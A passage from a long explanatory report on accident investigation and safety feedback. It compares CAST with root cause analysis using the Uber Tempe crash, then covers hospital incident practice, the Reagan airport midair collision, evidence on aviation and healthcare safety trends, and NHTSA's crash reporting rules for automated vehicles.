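3. **Examine each controller.** For every person, organisation or device in the structure, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and what process model and circumstances made that seem reasonable.

4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** This covers problems that no single controller shows, such as poor communication, conflicting assumptions and gradual drift towards higher risk.

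5. **Recommend changes.** These should strengthen the control structure against similar losses, including losses that begin with a different event.

The order matters because an analyst who draws the whole structure before discussing the operator has to account for every level of it. A blank next to "managers" makes it harder to forget to ask about them.

### Tempe analysed both ways

The chain of "whys" that ends at the phone leads to one constraint, that operators must watch the road. Uber already had that rule and already dismissed people for using phones. Stopping there might lead to useful improvements in enforcement, but it would not change the software, the disabled brakes or the use of a single operator.

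A CAST analysis of the same evidence produces a longer list.

| Controller | Decision | Why it seemed reasonable | Constraint to add or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Suppress braking for one second, then brake hard only if that would prevent the crash | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | The car must brake for a likely collision without delay, even if only to soften it |
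| Uber, with Volvo's help | Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | The radars interfered and the brakes could not rank commands | Nobody may disable a safeguard before replacing everything it does |
| Uber's managers | Put one operator in each car instead of two | A tablet had made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | Someone, or some device, must notice within seconds if the operator stops watching |
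| Supervisors | Rarely review video of operators | Nobody had reported this operator, who had won a performance reward | Supervisors must check a regular sample of every operator's trips |
| Arizona | Require no application for tests with a person in the car | The person inside apparently counted as the safeguard | The state must review a company's plan for crashes and inattention before testing starts |

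The fourth stage shows how these decisions combined. Uber's instructors taught operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and rehearsed this with motorised dummies. Operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. Yet another part of the company had designed the software without allowing for them, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The software engineers relied on the operator to stay attentive, and about five months before the crash, managers removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive. Each decision weakened a defence that someone else was counting on, as separate cost-cutting decisions had done before the ferry capsized at Zeebrugge.

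Uber's feedback was also poor. It recorded its video checks only when it found an infraction, so it could not say how often it had checked. Without that number, it could not tell whether the 18 offenders it found meant that phone use was common or rare. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, but did not find out whether its main safeguard worked. Macrae adds that staff could not halt testing over a safety concern, and that drivers reportedly felt pressured to cover more miles.

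Uber's later changes show that the longer list was practical. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, ended the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, and fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no extra false alarms, but it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would happen on faster roads.

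The NTSB found nearly all of these things in the Tempe crash without CAST, so the case doesn't prove that only CAST can find them. The NTSB's "probable cause" is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her, which is where the event chain ends. But it lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. All six of its recommendations went to organisations: two each to NHTSA and Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. However, someone who reads only the first sentence of the probable cause will blame the operator.

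An investigator using CAST would also ask what lies behind a poor "safety culture", because an investigation can stop too early there too. The NTSB describes what Uber lacked, including a safety plan and a dedicated safety manager, but says much less about why a company with more than 1,000 people developing self-driving cars thought it could do without them. Until someone explains that, a new safety department may face the same pressures as the managers who removed the second operator.

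### What happened in healthcare

Hospitals have widely adopted root cause analysis, but their investigators usually have less time and independence than the NTSB's. Peerally and colleagues (2017) argued in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name encourages a search for one cause. They also criticised hospital investigations for their uneven quality, for producing many weak remedies, and for examining one incident in one organisation at a time.

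England has since replaced its rules requiring health service organisations to investigate every incident that met a definition of "serious", normally within 60 working days. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in 2022, lets each organisation plan which kinds of incident to study in depth and which need only a quicker response, such as a team discussion soon afterwards. Organisations must still fully investigate some events, including deaths probably caused by problems in care. The framework also favours examining the whole system of work over searching for root causes.

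If the invented hospital's investigators have 1,200 hours a year, they can spend 30 hours on each of 40 incidents or 120 hours on each of ten. Thirty hours may be enough to interview the nurse and read the pump log. With 120 hours, they could also watch several shifts, talk to the pharmacists who set the dose limits and ask the manufacturer why the warnings look alike. If 25 of the 40 incidents were versions of the same problem, the hospital would lose little by studying only a few of those 25 in depth.

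The saving depends on choosing the right incidents to investigate, though, and a hospital that makes this choice itself can avoid embarrassing ones. It might also mistake an incident with a new cause for a familiar one. An outside reviewer could guard against both problems by examining a random sample of the incidents the hospital decided not to investigate. Doing fewer investigations helps patients only if the remaining ones lead to better changes.

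### Objections to CAST

CAST looks expensive. Investigators have to interview managers and regulators as well as the people at the scene, and the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash even with legal powers and cooperative parties. Leveson says that in her experience her methods cost less than the existing ones. That may be true in the long run if one thorough analysis prevents several accidents, but as with STPA, the claim comes from the method's developer. A small hospital could not afford a full CAST analysis of every medication error and would have to save it for a few events, as England's framework suggests.

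The result also depends on the analyst. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson wanted a less subjective way to explain accidents than event chains, which she criticises because investigators choose which events to include. But a CAST analyst also has to choose how far the control structure extends. For Tempe, it could stop at Uber's managers or go on to Uber's investors and Congress, and each extra level would produce more recommendations. When Macrae reanalysed the crash from 48 documents using a different method, he sorted the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural categories. His account overlaps with much of the NTSB's, which is reassuring, but the categories were his own. Analysts can reduce the problem by stating where they drew the boundary and why, and by asking a second analyst to draw the structure independently.

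CAST does not remove hindsight bias either. An analyst who knows that someone died will look for weaknesses at every level, and most organisations have some. When the NTSB wrote its report, 62 developers held permits to test self-driving cars in California. If investigators had examined the others as closely as they examined Uber, they might have found companies that had no safety manager but had not had a fatal crash. This would make it harder to say how much difference a safety manager would have made at Uber, though it would not show that lacking one was harmless.

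Controlled comparisons could settle some of this, but there are few of them, and a fair one is hard to design. Researchers could give the same case files and the same number of hours to equally experienced teams, some trained in CAST and others in root cause analysis, then ask judges who don't know which method each team used to rate the recommendations. This would show whether CAST leads people to propose better changes, but not whether those changes prevent accidents, because most organisations have too few accidents to compare. For common harms such as medication errors, researchers could randomly assign hospitals to one method or the other and follow them for several years.

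Until such trials exist, the case for CAST rests mainly on its reasoning and on examples like Tempe, where looking beyond the operator revealed dangers that would have remained if she had been replaced. A hospital or company can use much of that reasoning without adopting the whole method. Before closing an investigation that attributes the harm to someone's mistake, it can ask what would prevent the next person's mistake from causing the same harm.

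## Turning findings into changes

Findings from audits, investigations and reports improve safety only when someone acts on them. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, divides learning into five steps: reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, carrying them out, and monitoring whether they work. An organisation has to complete all five, so losses at each step compound. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of events would lead to a change that someone had checked (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

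The guidance also uses a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people only correct an error, while in double-loop learning they also question the assumptions that led to it. Leveson recommends questioning those assumptions, but people easily skip this step because the problem looks solved once the error is corrected.

### From a finding to the next audit

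The invented hospital's hazard analysis assumed that nurses could reach a prescriber within ten minutes, and two reports of longer waits within a month would trigger a response. If two night nurses send such reports, the safety team could follow these steps.

1. Log the finding. The team records what each nurse saw, when and where, and keeps this separate from any explanation. Findings from audits, investigations and reports go into the same log, so that staff can match them. If the hospital decides not to act on a finding, it stays in the log with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

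2. Name the constraint or assumption that the finding contradicts. Here it is the ten-minute assumption, which supports the rule that nurses must not start a dose above the limit until the prescriber has confirmed it. If nothing in the analysis matches the finding, the team has discovered a gap.

3. Revise the hazard analysis. A nurse who cannot reach a doctor may override the warning and risk an overdose, or wait while the patient goes without the drug. The finding therefore affects both hazards. The team also looks for other night-time procedures that depend on the same doctor.

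4. Choose a corrective action. The planned response was to change the on-call rota, but phone records show that the doctor on call covers three wards and cannot answer during an emergency. The team chooses a phone system that passes an unanswered call to a second doctor after three minutes.

5. Assign an owner and a deadline. The owner needs the budget and authority to make the change, which many safety officers lack. If the deadline passes, the finding goes to the owner's superior. Someone also has to decide how to protect patients until the new phones work.

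6. Test the effect. The team sets a pass mark beforehand, for example that doctors answer 95 per cent of night calls within ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent before. Installing the phones is not evidence that they help. The team also checks that the second doctor is not neglecting other patients.

7. Put the change on the next audit's list. After two mid-air collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked companies that run air traffic control towers to use the accidents in controller training. One company, Serco, also added the new training to its audit checklist until February 2019, as the NTSB recounts in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

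8. Tell the reporters. The two nurses should hear what the hospital found and what it will change, or why it will change nothing. They will also be among the first to notice if the new phones don't work.

### Stronger and weaker remedies

The fourth step often decides whether the rest is worth doing. Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. Kellogg, Hettinger, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, give the ranking in its simplest form: design the hazard out, failing that put a physical guard against it, and failing that warn people. Longer versions put checklists in the middle, below design changes, and training near the bottom. For the tenfold overdose in the invented hospital, the options might be:

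| Remedy | What has to go right each time |
|---|---|
| The pump cannot exceed a maximum flow rate | The cap must be low enough to prevent harm |
| The pump will not start a very high dose until a second nurse enters a code | The second nurse must check the dose before typing |
| Nurses complete a checklist before starting the pump | The nurse must read each item and not just tick it |
| Nurses attend a class on dose errors | The nurse must have attended, remember the lesson and not be distracted |

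Training also loses its effect as staff leave. If a quarter of a hospital's nurses leave each year and new ones replace them, about 44 per cent of the nurses will have missed a class held only once, two years earlier.

The ranking is a guide to what to consider first. A design change can create a new hazard, as the second nurse's code does when a patient needs a drug urgently. It can also take years, as it has on the Jubilee line, so a hospital may need a weaker remedy in the meantime, with a date for replacing it. Training is also the right remedy when people lack knowledge they need. The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on trials in hospitals, and Kellogg and colleagues note that many authors have "asserted" that education and policy changes are weaker than redesign.

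One study examined 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 led to any proposed solution. The most common type of solution was training (20 per cent), followed by changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2 per cent). The abstract gives the total as 731 solutions, but the results section gives 499, which fits the reported average of 4.7 for each analysis that led to a solution.

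One of those investigations concerned a surgical sponge left inside a patient. The team decided that the sponge-counting policy was effective as written, blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. The policy assumed that people would count correctly, and the team kept that assumption even though the incident was evidence against it. A stronger remedy might have been a sponge that a scanner could detect before the surgeon closed the wound.

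Cases of objects left inside patients recurred throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated each one. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the proposed solutions. This is plausible, but they did not test whether staff carried out the solutions, or compare the hospital with one that chose stronger ones. They believe the hospital was typical of US hospitals, but their data come from one institution and are now old.

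The hospital's procedure may also have encouraged weak remedies. Each team of six to eight people usually met only once or twice and had to decide whether staff had met the "standard of care", which directed attention to how people behaved. A team that stops once it finds that a nurse met the standard will propose no changes, even if the pump the nurse used was badly designed.

### Three Mile Island

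At the hospital, investigators examined each event but often chose a weak response. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the feedback process failed at an earlier step, because nobody had put together the reports of eleven stuck valves at other plants over nine years.

Each plant had little reason to worry. If the industry had fifty plants, for example, a manager looking only at local records could expect to see one such failure in about forty years (50 × 9 ÷ 11 ≈ 41). It would seem a rare fault to repair, even though it happened more than once a year across the industry. If the regulator had seen the pattern, it could have asked whether operators were right to count on the valve closing, and whether they would notice if it did not.

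Leveson recounts the engineers' warning about what operators were learning to do. Nobody acted on it, so the loop broke in a second place. Better analysis of the valve reports would not have fixed this, because the engineers had already done the analysis. Someone needed to be responsible for accepting their warning or giving reasons for rejecting it.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank, and the jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. According to the NTSB, a helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide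 path, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them.

Audits, incident reviews and reports had all provided evidence of the danger. Compliance checks at the control tower had raised concerns about conflicts between helicopters and airplanes. A near miss in the same area in 2013 led controllers to form a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.

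Radar recorded far more encounters than pilots reported. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these cases (a separate count from the pilots' 85 reports), they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The larger number overstates the danger, because pilots who have each other in sight are allowed to pass within a mile, and the radar counts do not show when they did. Analysts also compiled these figures after the collision, when they knew what to look for. But years before the collision, the controllers had identified the danger on Route 4, so the case against the FAA does not depend on hindsight.

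The working group's proposal to move the route went to the tower's manager, and members recalled no formal reply. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the group's requests or any reply. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office refused because its specifications used that term only for places on the ground. It did adopt changes to helicopter zone boundaries that the group had proposed to reduce noise.

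The FAA also missed chances to question the assumption that pilots could keep their aircraft apart by sight. Its rules required a yearly review of the helicopter charts, but it could not produce records of these reviews for Washington. An automated system flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers had focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. Checking only for violations would not reveal the danger of a route that let a helicopter legally pass 75 feet beneath a jet.

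A familiar statistic was also reassuring. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But this rate could not include the encounters closest to the runway, because the onboard system does not give these instructions below about 900 feet.

Army helicopter pilots generally believed that staying below Route 4's maximum height would keep them clear of traffic landing on runway 33. Analysts later found that 49 per cent of flights on that part of the route had exceeded the maximum at least once. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area.

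The FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the collision and three days after the NTSB urgently recommended restricting it. The FAA was able to remove it, even though it had stayed in place since 2013. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put the route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet.

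### Why organisations do not act

Acting on a finding costs money now, while the accident it might prevent may never happen even if nothing changes. FAA managers resisted when staff tried to reduce arrivals at Reagan airport, and controllers learned to "make it work". An Army official told the NTSB that the Pentagon required the Army to monitor flight data but had declined to fund the monitoring.

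Even an accident may not change these priorities for long. Denyer and Pilbeam's *Learning from failures in complex systems* describes three disasters at BP. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery found that cost-cutting had compromised safety. A year later, corroded BP pipelines spilled oil in Alaska, where regulators had already warned the company. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, and investigators again found weak oversight and a poor safety culture.

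Responsibility may also be so divided that no one who knows about a problem has the power to fix it. In Washington, the FAA controlled the routes, the military made most of the helicopter flights, and the airlines set their own schedules. PSA Airlines studied its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar data. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, adds that the FAA required operators to share hazard information with outsiders but did not require the same of its own air traffic organisation.

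Sharing a finding can be enough to bring about change. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator learned of this, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved soon after such an event, while the data still exist.

Important reports can also be hard to find among the others. The 85 reports of close calls with helicopters made up about one in 190 of the 16,116 pilot reports about Reagan airport. Among controllers' mandatory reports, the proportion was about one in 1,900. Hiring more people to read the reports would help only if they knew what to look for. The FAA could instead have searched its radar data for helicopters passing close to airliners, but it had no standard definition of "too close".

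Recommendations can be hard to carry out. Denyer and Pilbeam asked 30 British safety experts about learning from failure, and they considered specific rules easier to put into practice than broad principles. The same is true of the NTSB's recommendations. The FAA could close a stretch of Route 4 within days, but the NTSB also wants it to improve its safety culture, and that work has no obvious end. However, organisations that choose only the easy rules may not change the managers and pressures that led to the last accident.

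Some findings are too urgent to wait for a finished remedy, so someone needs the authority to stop the operation in the meantime. The controllers' working group could only make proposals, and Uber's staff could not halt testing in Tempe. An organisation should name the person who can stop work and decide in advance what would justify stopping, because every uneventful day makes a halt seem less necessary. Stopping can also create dangers. Police and medical helicopters used Route 4 along the Potomac, so the NTSB asked the FAA to provide an alternative as well as restrict the route.

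Fear of liability is another obstacle on ESReDA's list. A company that records a hazard but doesn't fix it may create evidence for a future lawsuit, so its lawyers may prefer vague findings. The company therefore has reason to record its decisions promptly and fix what it can, since a missing record also makes it harder to show that anyone took the hazard seriously.

### Proof that a loop is closed

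Organisations often call a recommendation "closed", but that can mean several things. The NTSB has separate grades for acceptable action, for an acceptable response that is still under way, and for action that goes further than it asked. These grades mainly reflect what the recipient did. For example, the NTSB closed its recommendation about controller training after the companies described their new courses. Those descriptions are not evidence that controllers became better at preventing collisions.

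A board member, a patient or a passengers' group can ask for more:

- the original finding, with its date and source;
- the part of the hazard analysis that changed, or the reason why nothing did;
- evidence from the work itself that the change is in place, such as equipment logs or an auditor's observations;
- the test result, alongside the pass mark that the organisation set beforehand;
- the result of the next audit, and the reply to whoever reported the problem.

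The organisation should also say how long it monitored a change before declaring it a success. If a device failed once in 200 uses before the change, 600 uses without a failure would be good evidence of improvement, because a run that long would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if the failure rate had stayed the same.

When accidents are rare, as with the open doors on the Jubilee line, the organisation needs to count something more frequent. Near Reagan airport, airliners and helicopters came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other about 2.2 times a month. If such encounters occurred at random and traffic stayed the same, the chance of two months without one would be only about one per cent. Outsiders could make this check if the FAA adopted the NTSB's recommendation to define close encounters and publish a database of where they occur.

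## Whether these systems reduce harm

Organisations can easily count the reports they receive or the investigations they finish, but these counts don't show whether fewer people get hurt. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, calculated the share of accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 that each region had completed. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, had the highest share, at 81 per cent. Yet its airlines had 2.26 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with 0.18 in North Asia, where countries had completed 67 per cent. The regions differ in many other ways, and some had only a few accidents a year, so the comparison doesn't mean that investigations are useless, only that a region's completion rate is a poor guide to how safe its flights are.

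### Aviation's record

Flying has become far safer over the long run. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk has roughly halved each decade. IATA, which counts fatal accidents instead of deaths, found one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

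Figures for a single year are harder to interpret. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven the year before, while ICAO counted four, down from ten. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, and IATA's definition is broader. Deaths rose in both counts, largely because one crash, Air India flight 171, killed 260 people. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out that crash because investigators have not yet determined its cause, so its table still shows no 787 lost in an accident.

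In 1997, two commissions recommended cutting the US aviation accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. That year, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for risks in accident data and voluntary reports and develops safety measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says that the fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008.

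The 83 per cent figure can't be a simple comparison of deaths in 1998 and 2008. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death on US airlines in 1998 and three in 2008, which is an increase. The totals also vary widely from year to year, from 380 in 1996 to eight in 1997. The figure must come from averages over longer periods or from an estimate, and the FAA's article doesn't explain the calculation.

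The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". On such a measure, a crash that kills everyone on board counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as a half, whatever the size of the aircraft. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts 65 accidents at 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. The 2025 collision near Reagan airport killed everyone on the jet, so it alone added one planeload, more than the average total for a year and a half.

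Fatal accidents on US airlines fell from 71 between 1983 and 2000 to 23 between 2001 and 2017, according to NTSB figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from safety feedback.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

The FAA credits the 83 per cent fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Barnett also names several causes, including collision avoidance systems, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB.

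New aircraft could account for a large share. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for the third generation of jets, which introduced electronic cockpit displays. The fourth generation, whose computers help to stop pilots losing control, has a rate of 0.04 and made 59 per cent of flights in 2025. Suppose neither rate had ever changed, and airlines had simply replaced part of an all-third-generation fleet until they reached today's mix:

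**0.59 × 0.04 + 0.41 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08**

The overall rate would have fallen by about 42 per cent even if nobody had learned anything from a report during that time. This figure probably overstates the aircraft's effect, because airlines that can afford new jets may also train their crews better. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights. Its statistics omit the Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation jet.

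Better data on aircraft would not fully separate the effect of feedback from the effects of new designs, rules and training, because feedback works partly through them. For example, pilots' reports helped to bring about the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, so any lives the rule saved count as effects of both reporting and regulation.

IATA runs a safety audit called IOSA, and airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) notes that the unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets. Aircraft type doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because IATA's members, which must be on the register if they are eligible, had 1.08 turboprop accidents per million flights, compared with 4.08 worldwide. However, members may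 also have more money, better airports and stricter regulators, and badly run airlines are less likely to seek an audit, so the figures are consistent with audits preventing accidents but don't show that they do.

### Healthcare's less certain record

Incident reports can't show whether hospitals have become safer, because staff report so little of the harm. Researchers therefore review samples of medical records. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine, Salmasian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed about 2,800 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. According to NEJM Journal Watch, nearly 24 per cent of the admissions involved at least one adverse event, meaning a physical injury from medical care that required extra treatment, extra monitoring or a longer hospital stay, or that led to death. The reviewers judged 23 per cent of the 978 events preventable. AHRQ PSNet's *The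 safety of inpatient health care* (2023) reports that about 7 per cent of admissions had a preventable event and 1 per cent had one that was serious or worse.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study of 1991 had found adverse events in 3.7 per cent of admissions. Fierce Healthcare points out that this earlier study used narrower criteria, so the sixfold difference does not by itself show that harm rose. Results also vary greatly with the methods used and the patients studied. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of studies that searched records for warning signs of harm, found adverse events in between 7 and 69 per cent of admissions. Reviewers judged from 7 to 93 per cent of the events preventable. *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery* found that 75 per cent of patients were harmed.

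More recent evidence on trends is limited. *Poor quality care in healthcare settings*, a 2025 review, estimates that about 10 to 12 per cent of hospital patients in high-income countries experience adverse events, and finds no significant reduction between 2015 and 2024. It draws on separate estimates, which may not be comparable. According to MDedge's *Adverse events reported in one-quarter of inpatient admissions*, Bates and colleagues note that several reports show fewer healthcare-acquired infections, but say it has been difficult to document improvement since 1991.

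*Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* compared a Spanish study from 2007 with data from one part of Catalonia in 2019, and found that the rate of adverse events reported by staff had fallen from 1.12 to 0.43 per cent. But staff may have reported a smaller share of them, and the two sets of data covered different places.

Hospitals have had incident reporting for about a quarter of a century, but its results are less clear than aviation's, for several reasons. An airline crash is obvious, while reviewers have to decide whether a patient's kidney failure came from a drug or from the illness. Hospital work is also more varied. A corrected approach chart helps every crew that flies that approach, but a better way to program infusion pumps does not prevent missed diagnoses. Follow-up has been weaker too, and few of the reports in the 2012 American study led to a policy change.

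An increase in sicker patients can also hide an improvement in safety. Suppose a hospital harms 10 per cent of its low-risk patients and 40 per cent of its high-risk patients, who make up a fifth of the total. Its overall harm rate is 16 per cent. It then cuts the risk for both groups by a quarter, to 7.5 and 30 per cent, but the high-risk share doubles to two-fifths. The overall rate rises to 16.5 per cent, although care has become safer for both groups. Hospitals therefore need to compare similar patients before they can tell whether a flat trend means that safety programmes failed.

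### How little a clean record proves

Aviation has clearer outcomes, but an airline that wants to test one new programme has the opposite problem of too few accidents. If each flight has a chance *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is the 95 per cent upper bound:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

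A record without losses can be weak evidence of safety, as Boeing's 747-8 shows. No 747-8 has been lost in an accident, but the type has made fewer than a million flights, so the upper bound on its loss rate is above three per million flights. Airbus puts the 2025 rate for all commercial jets at 0.17 per million, so the 747-8's record can't rule out a rate more than 17 times as high.

The recent world average is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, an airline that makes 1,000 flights a day would have about an even chance of going ten years without one, even if it started a new reporting system that did nothing. To show from its accident record alone that its rate was below the average, it would need 16.8 million flights without a fatal accident, which would take 46 years. Showing that its rate was less than half the average would take 92 years.

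A single crash would also be weak evidence about whether the programme had reduced the risk, because an airline of that size with an average risk has about a 6 per cent chance of a fatal accident in any year. Investigators could still learn from the crash why the programme missed the danger.

### What organisations can measure instead

Counting a more frequent event, such as the close encounters near Reagan airport, gives an answer sooner. If one flight in 1,000 makes an unsafe approach, the same airline would expect about 100 in 100 days. If a change to the procedure halved that risk, the airline would expect about 50, a drop that would almost never happen by chance. The airline still needs good reason to think that these approaches can lead to crashes, or it may repeat the mistake of companies that judge the risk of an explosion by counting injuries such as sprained ankles.

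The FAA describes a case in which the connection is fairly clear. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, and the FAA credits them with helping to almost eliminate one kind of crash on US passenger flights. But pilots' voluntary reports showed that some alerts sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take the alerts less seriously. Analysts who pool data from American airlines worked out what caused the false alerts, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team developed two measures to reduce them. Reports of false alerts then fell. The drop is evidence that the measures worked, but a count of the alerts themselves would be stronger evidence, because pilots may have grown tired of reporting them.

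Hospitals can review a random sample of records every year, using the same definitions and adjusting for how ill the patients were. *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance on 30-Day All-cause Mortality* used records like these for 39,597 Medicare patients with heart failure. It found that hospitals with high death and readmission rates also had more adverse events, with an adjusted risk 24 per cent higher than at the best performers. This suggests that the counts reflect the quality of care. Bates says in CRICO's *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions* that electronic tools can now measure harm for all patients, so sampling may eventually become unnecessary.

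None of these measures shows what would have happened without the programme, so organisations also need comparisons. A hospital group could introduce a new reporting system in randomly chosen hospitals first and in the others a year later. Trials are practical when the outcome is common, as the Cochrane review of audit and feedback showed for doctors' everyday decisions, but they would be far less useful for rare events such as plane crashes.

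### Learning from work that goes well

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, objects that studying failures neglects how work normally succeeds. He calls the conventional approach Safety-I and proposes Safety-II, which looks at what "goes right". This has some appeal in aviation, where IATA reported one accident for about every 760,000 flights in 2025. Someone who studied only accidents would learn nothing from the crews who adapted to bad weather or confusing instructions and landed safely.

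Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment imply a belief that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson says that in 40 years of work she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that many designs rely on operators to step in when equipment fails. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes money and attention from methods that work better. She argues that it focuses almost entirely on operators, although resilience has to be built into the whole system.

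Aviation practice supports her on the main point. LOSA observers watch ordinary flights, airlines monitor data from flights that end safely, and analysts use STPA to look for dangers that arise when every part works as designed. Hollnagel's criticism applies better where safety work consists mainly of reviewing harm, as in many hospitals. Even in aviation, Boeing says it is investing more in studying "safe or expected outcomes", which suggests that the company saw room for more such study.

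In the invented hospital, an investigator who examined only the two overdoses might have blamed the nurses for carelessness and missed that overriding a warning was usually the right thing to do.

But work can also go well by luck when safety constraints fail, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed. Anyone studying successful work therefore has to check whether those constraints held.

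## Reporting failures of AI in cars and medical devices

American regulators already collect reports on AI failures in two industries. Carmakers and robotaxi companies must report certain crashes, and medical device makers must report certain injuries and malfunctions, whether or not the device uses AI. Both requirements depend on somebody noticing an event, so they work much better for a car that hits a cyclist than for a diagnostic program that slowly becomes less accurate.

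### The crash reporting order

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The agency's older reporting rules were little help with automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, reports under those rules came only quarterly, covered deaths and injuries only when someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automation.

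The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. This category includes prototypes with a safety operator, such as the Uber car in Tempe. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA requires reports from the companies it names in the order, currently 106 manufacturers, developers and operators, but not from car owners.

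Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this window, the data would leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
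| Five days | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a vehicle needs towing | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. The company must report even an allegation it has not verified, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

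This version took effect in June 2025. Previously, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed, and of minor bumps in which another vehicle hit an automated car. When two companies know the same things about a crash, only one of them now has to report it.

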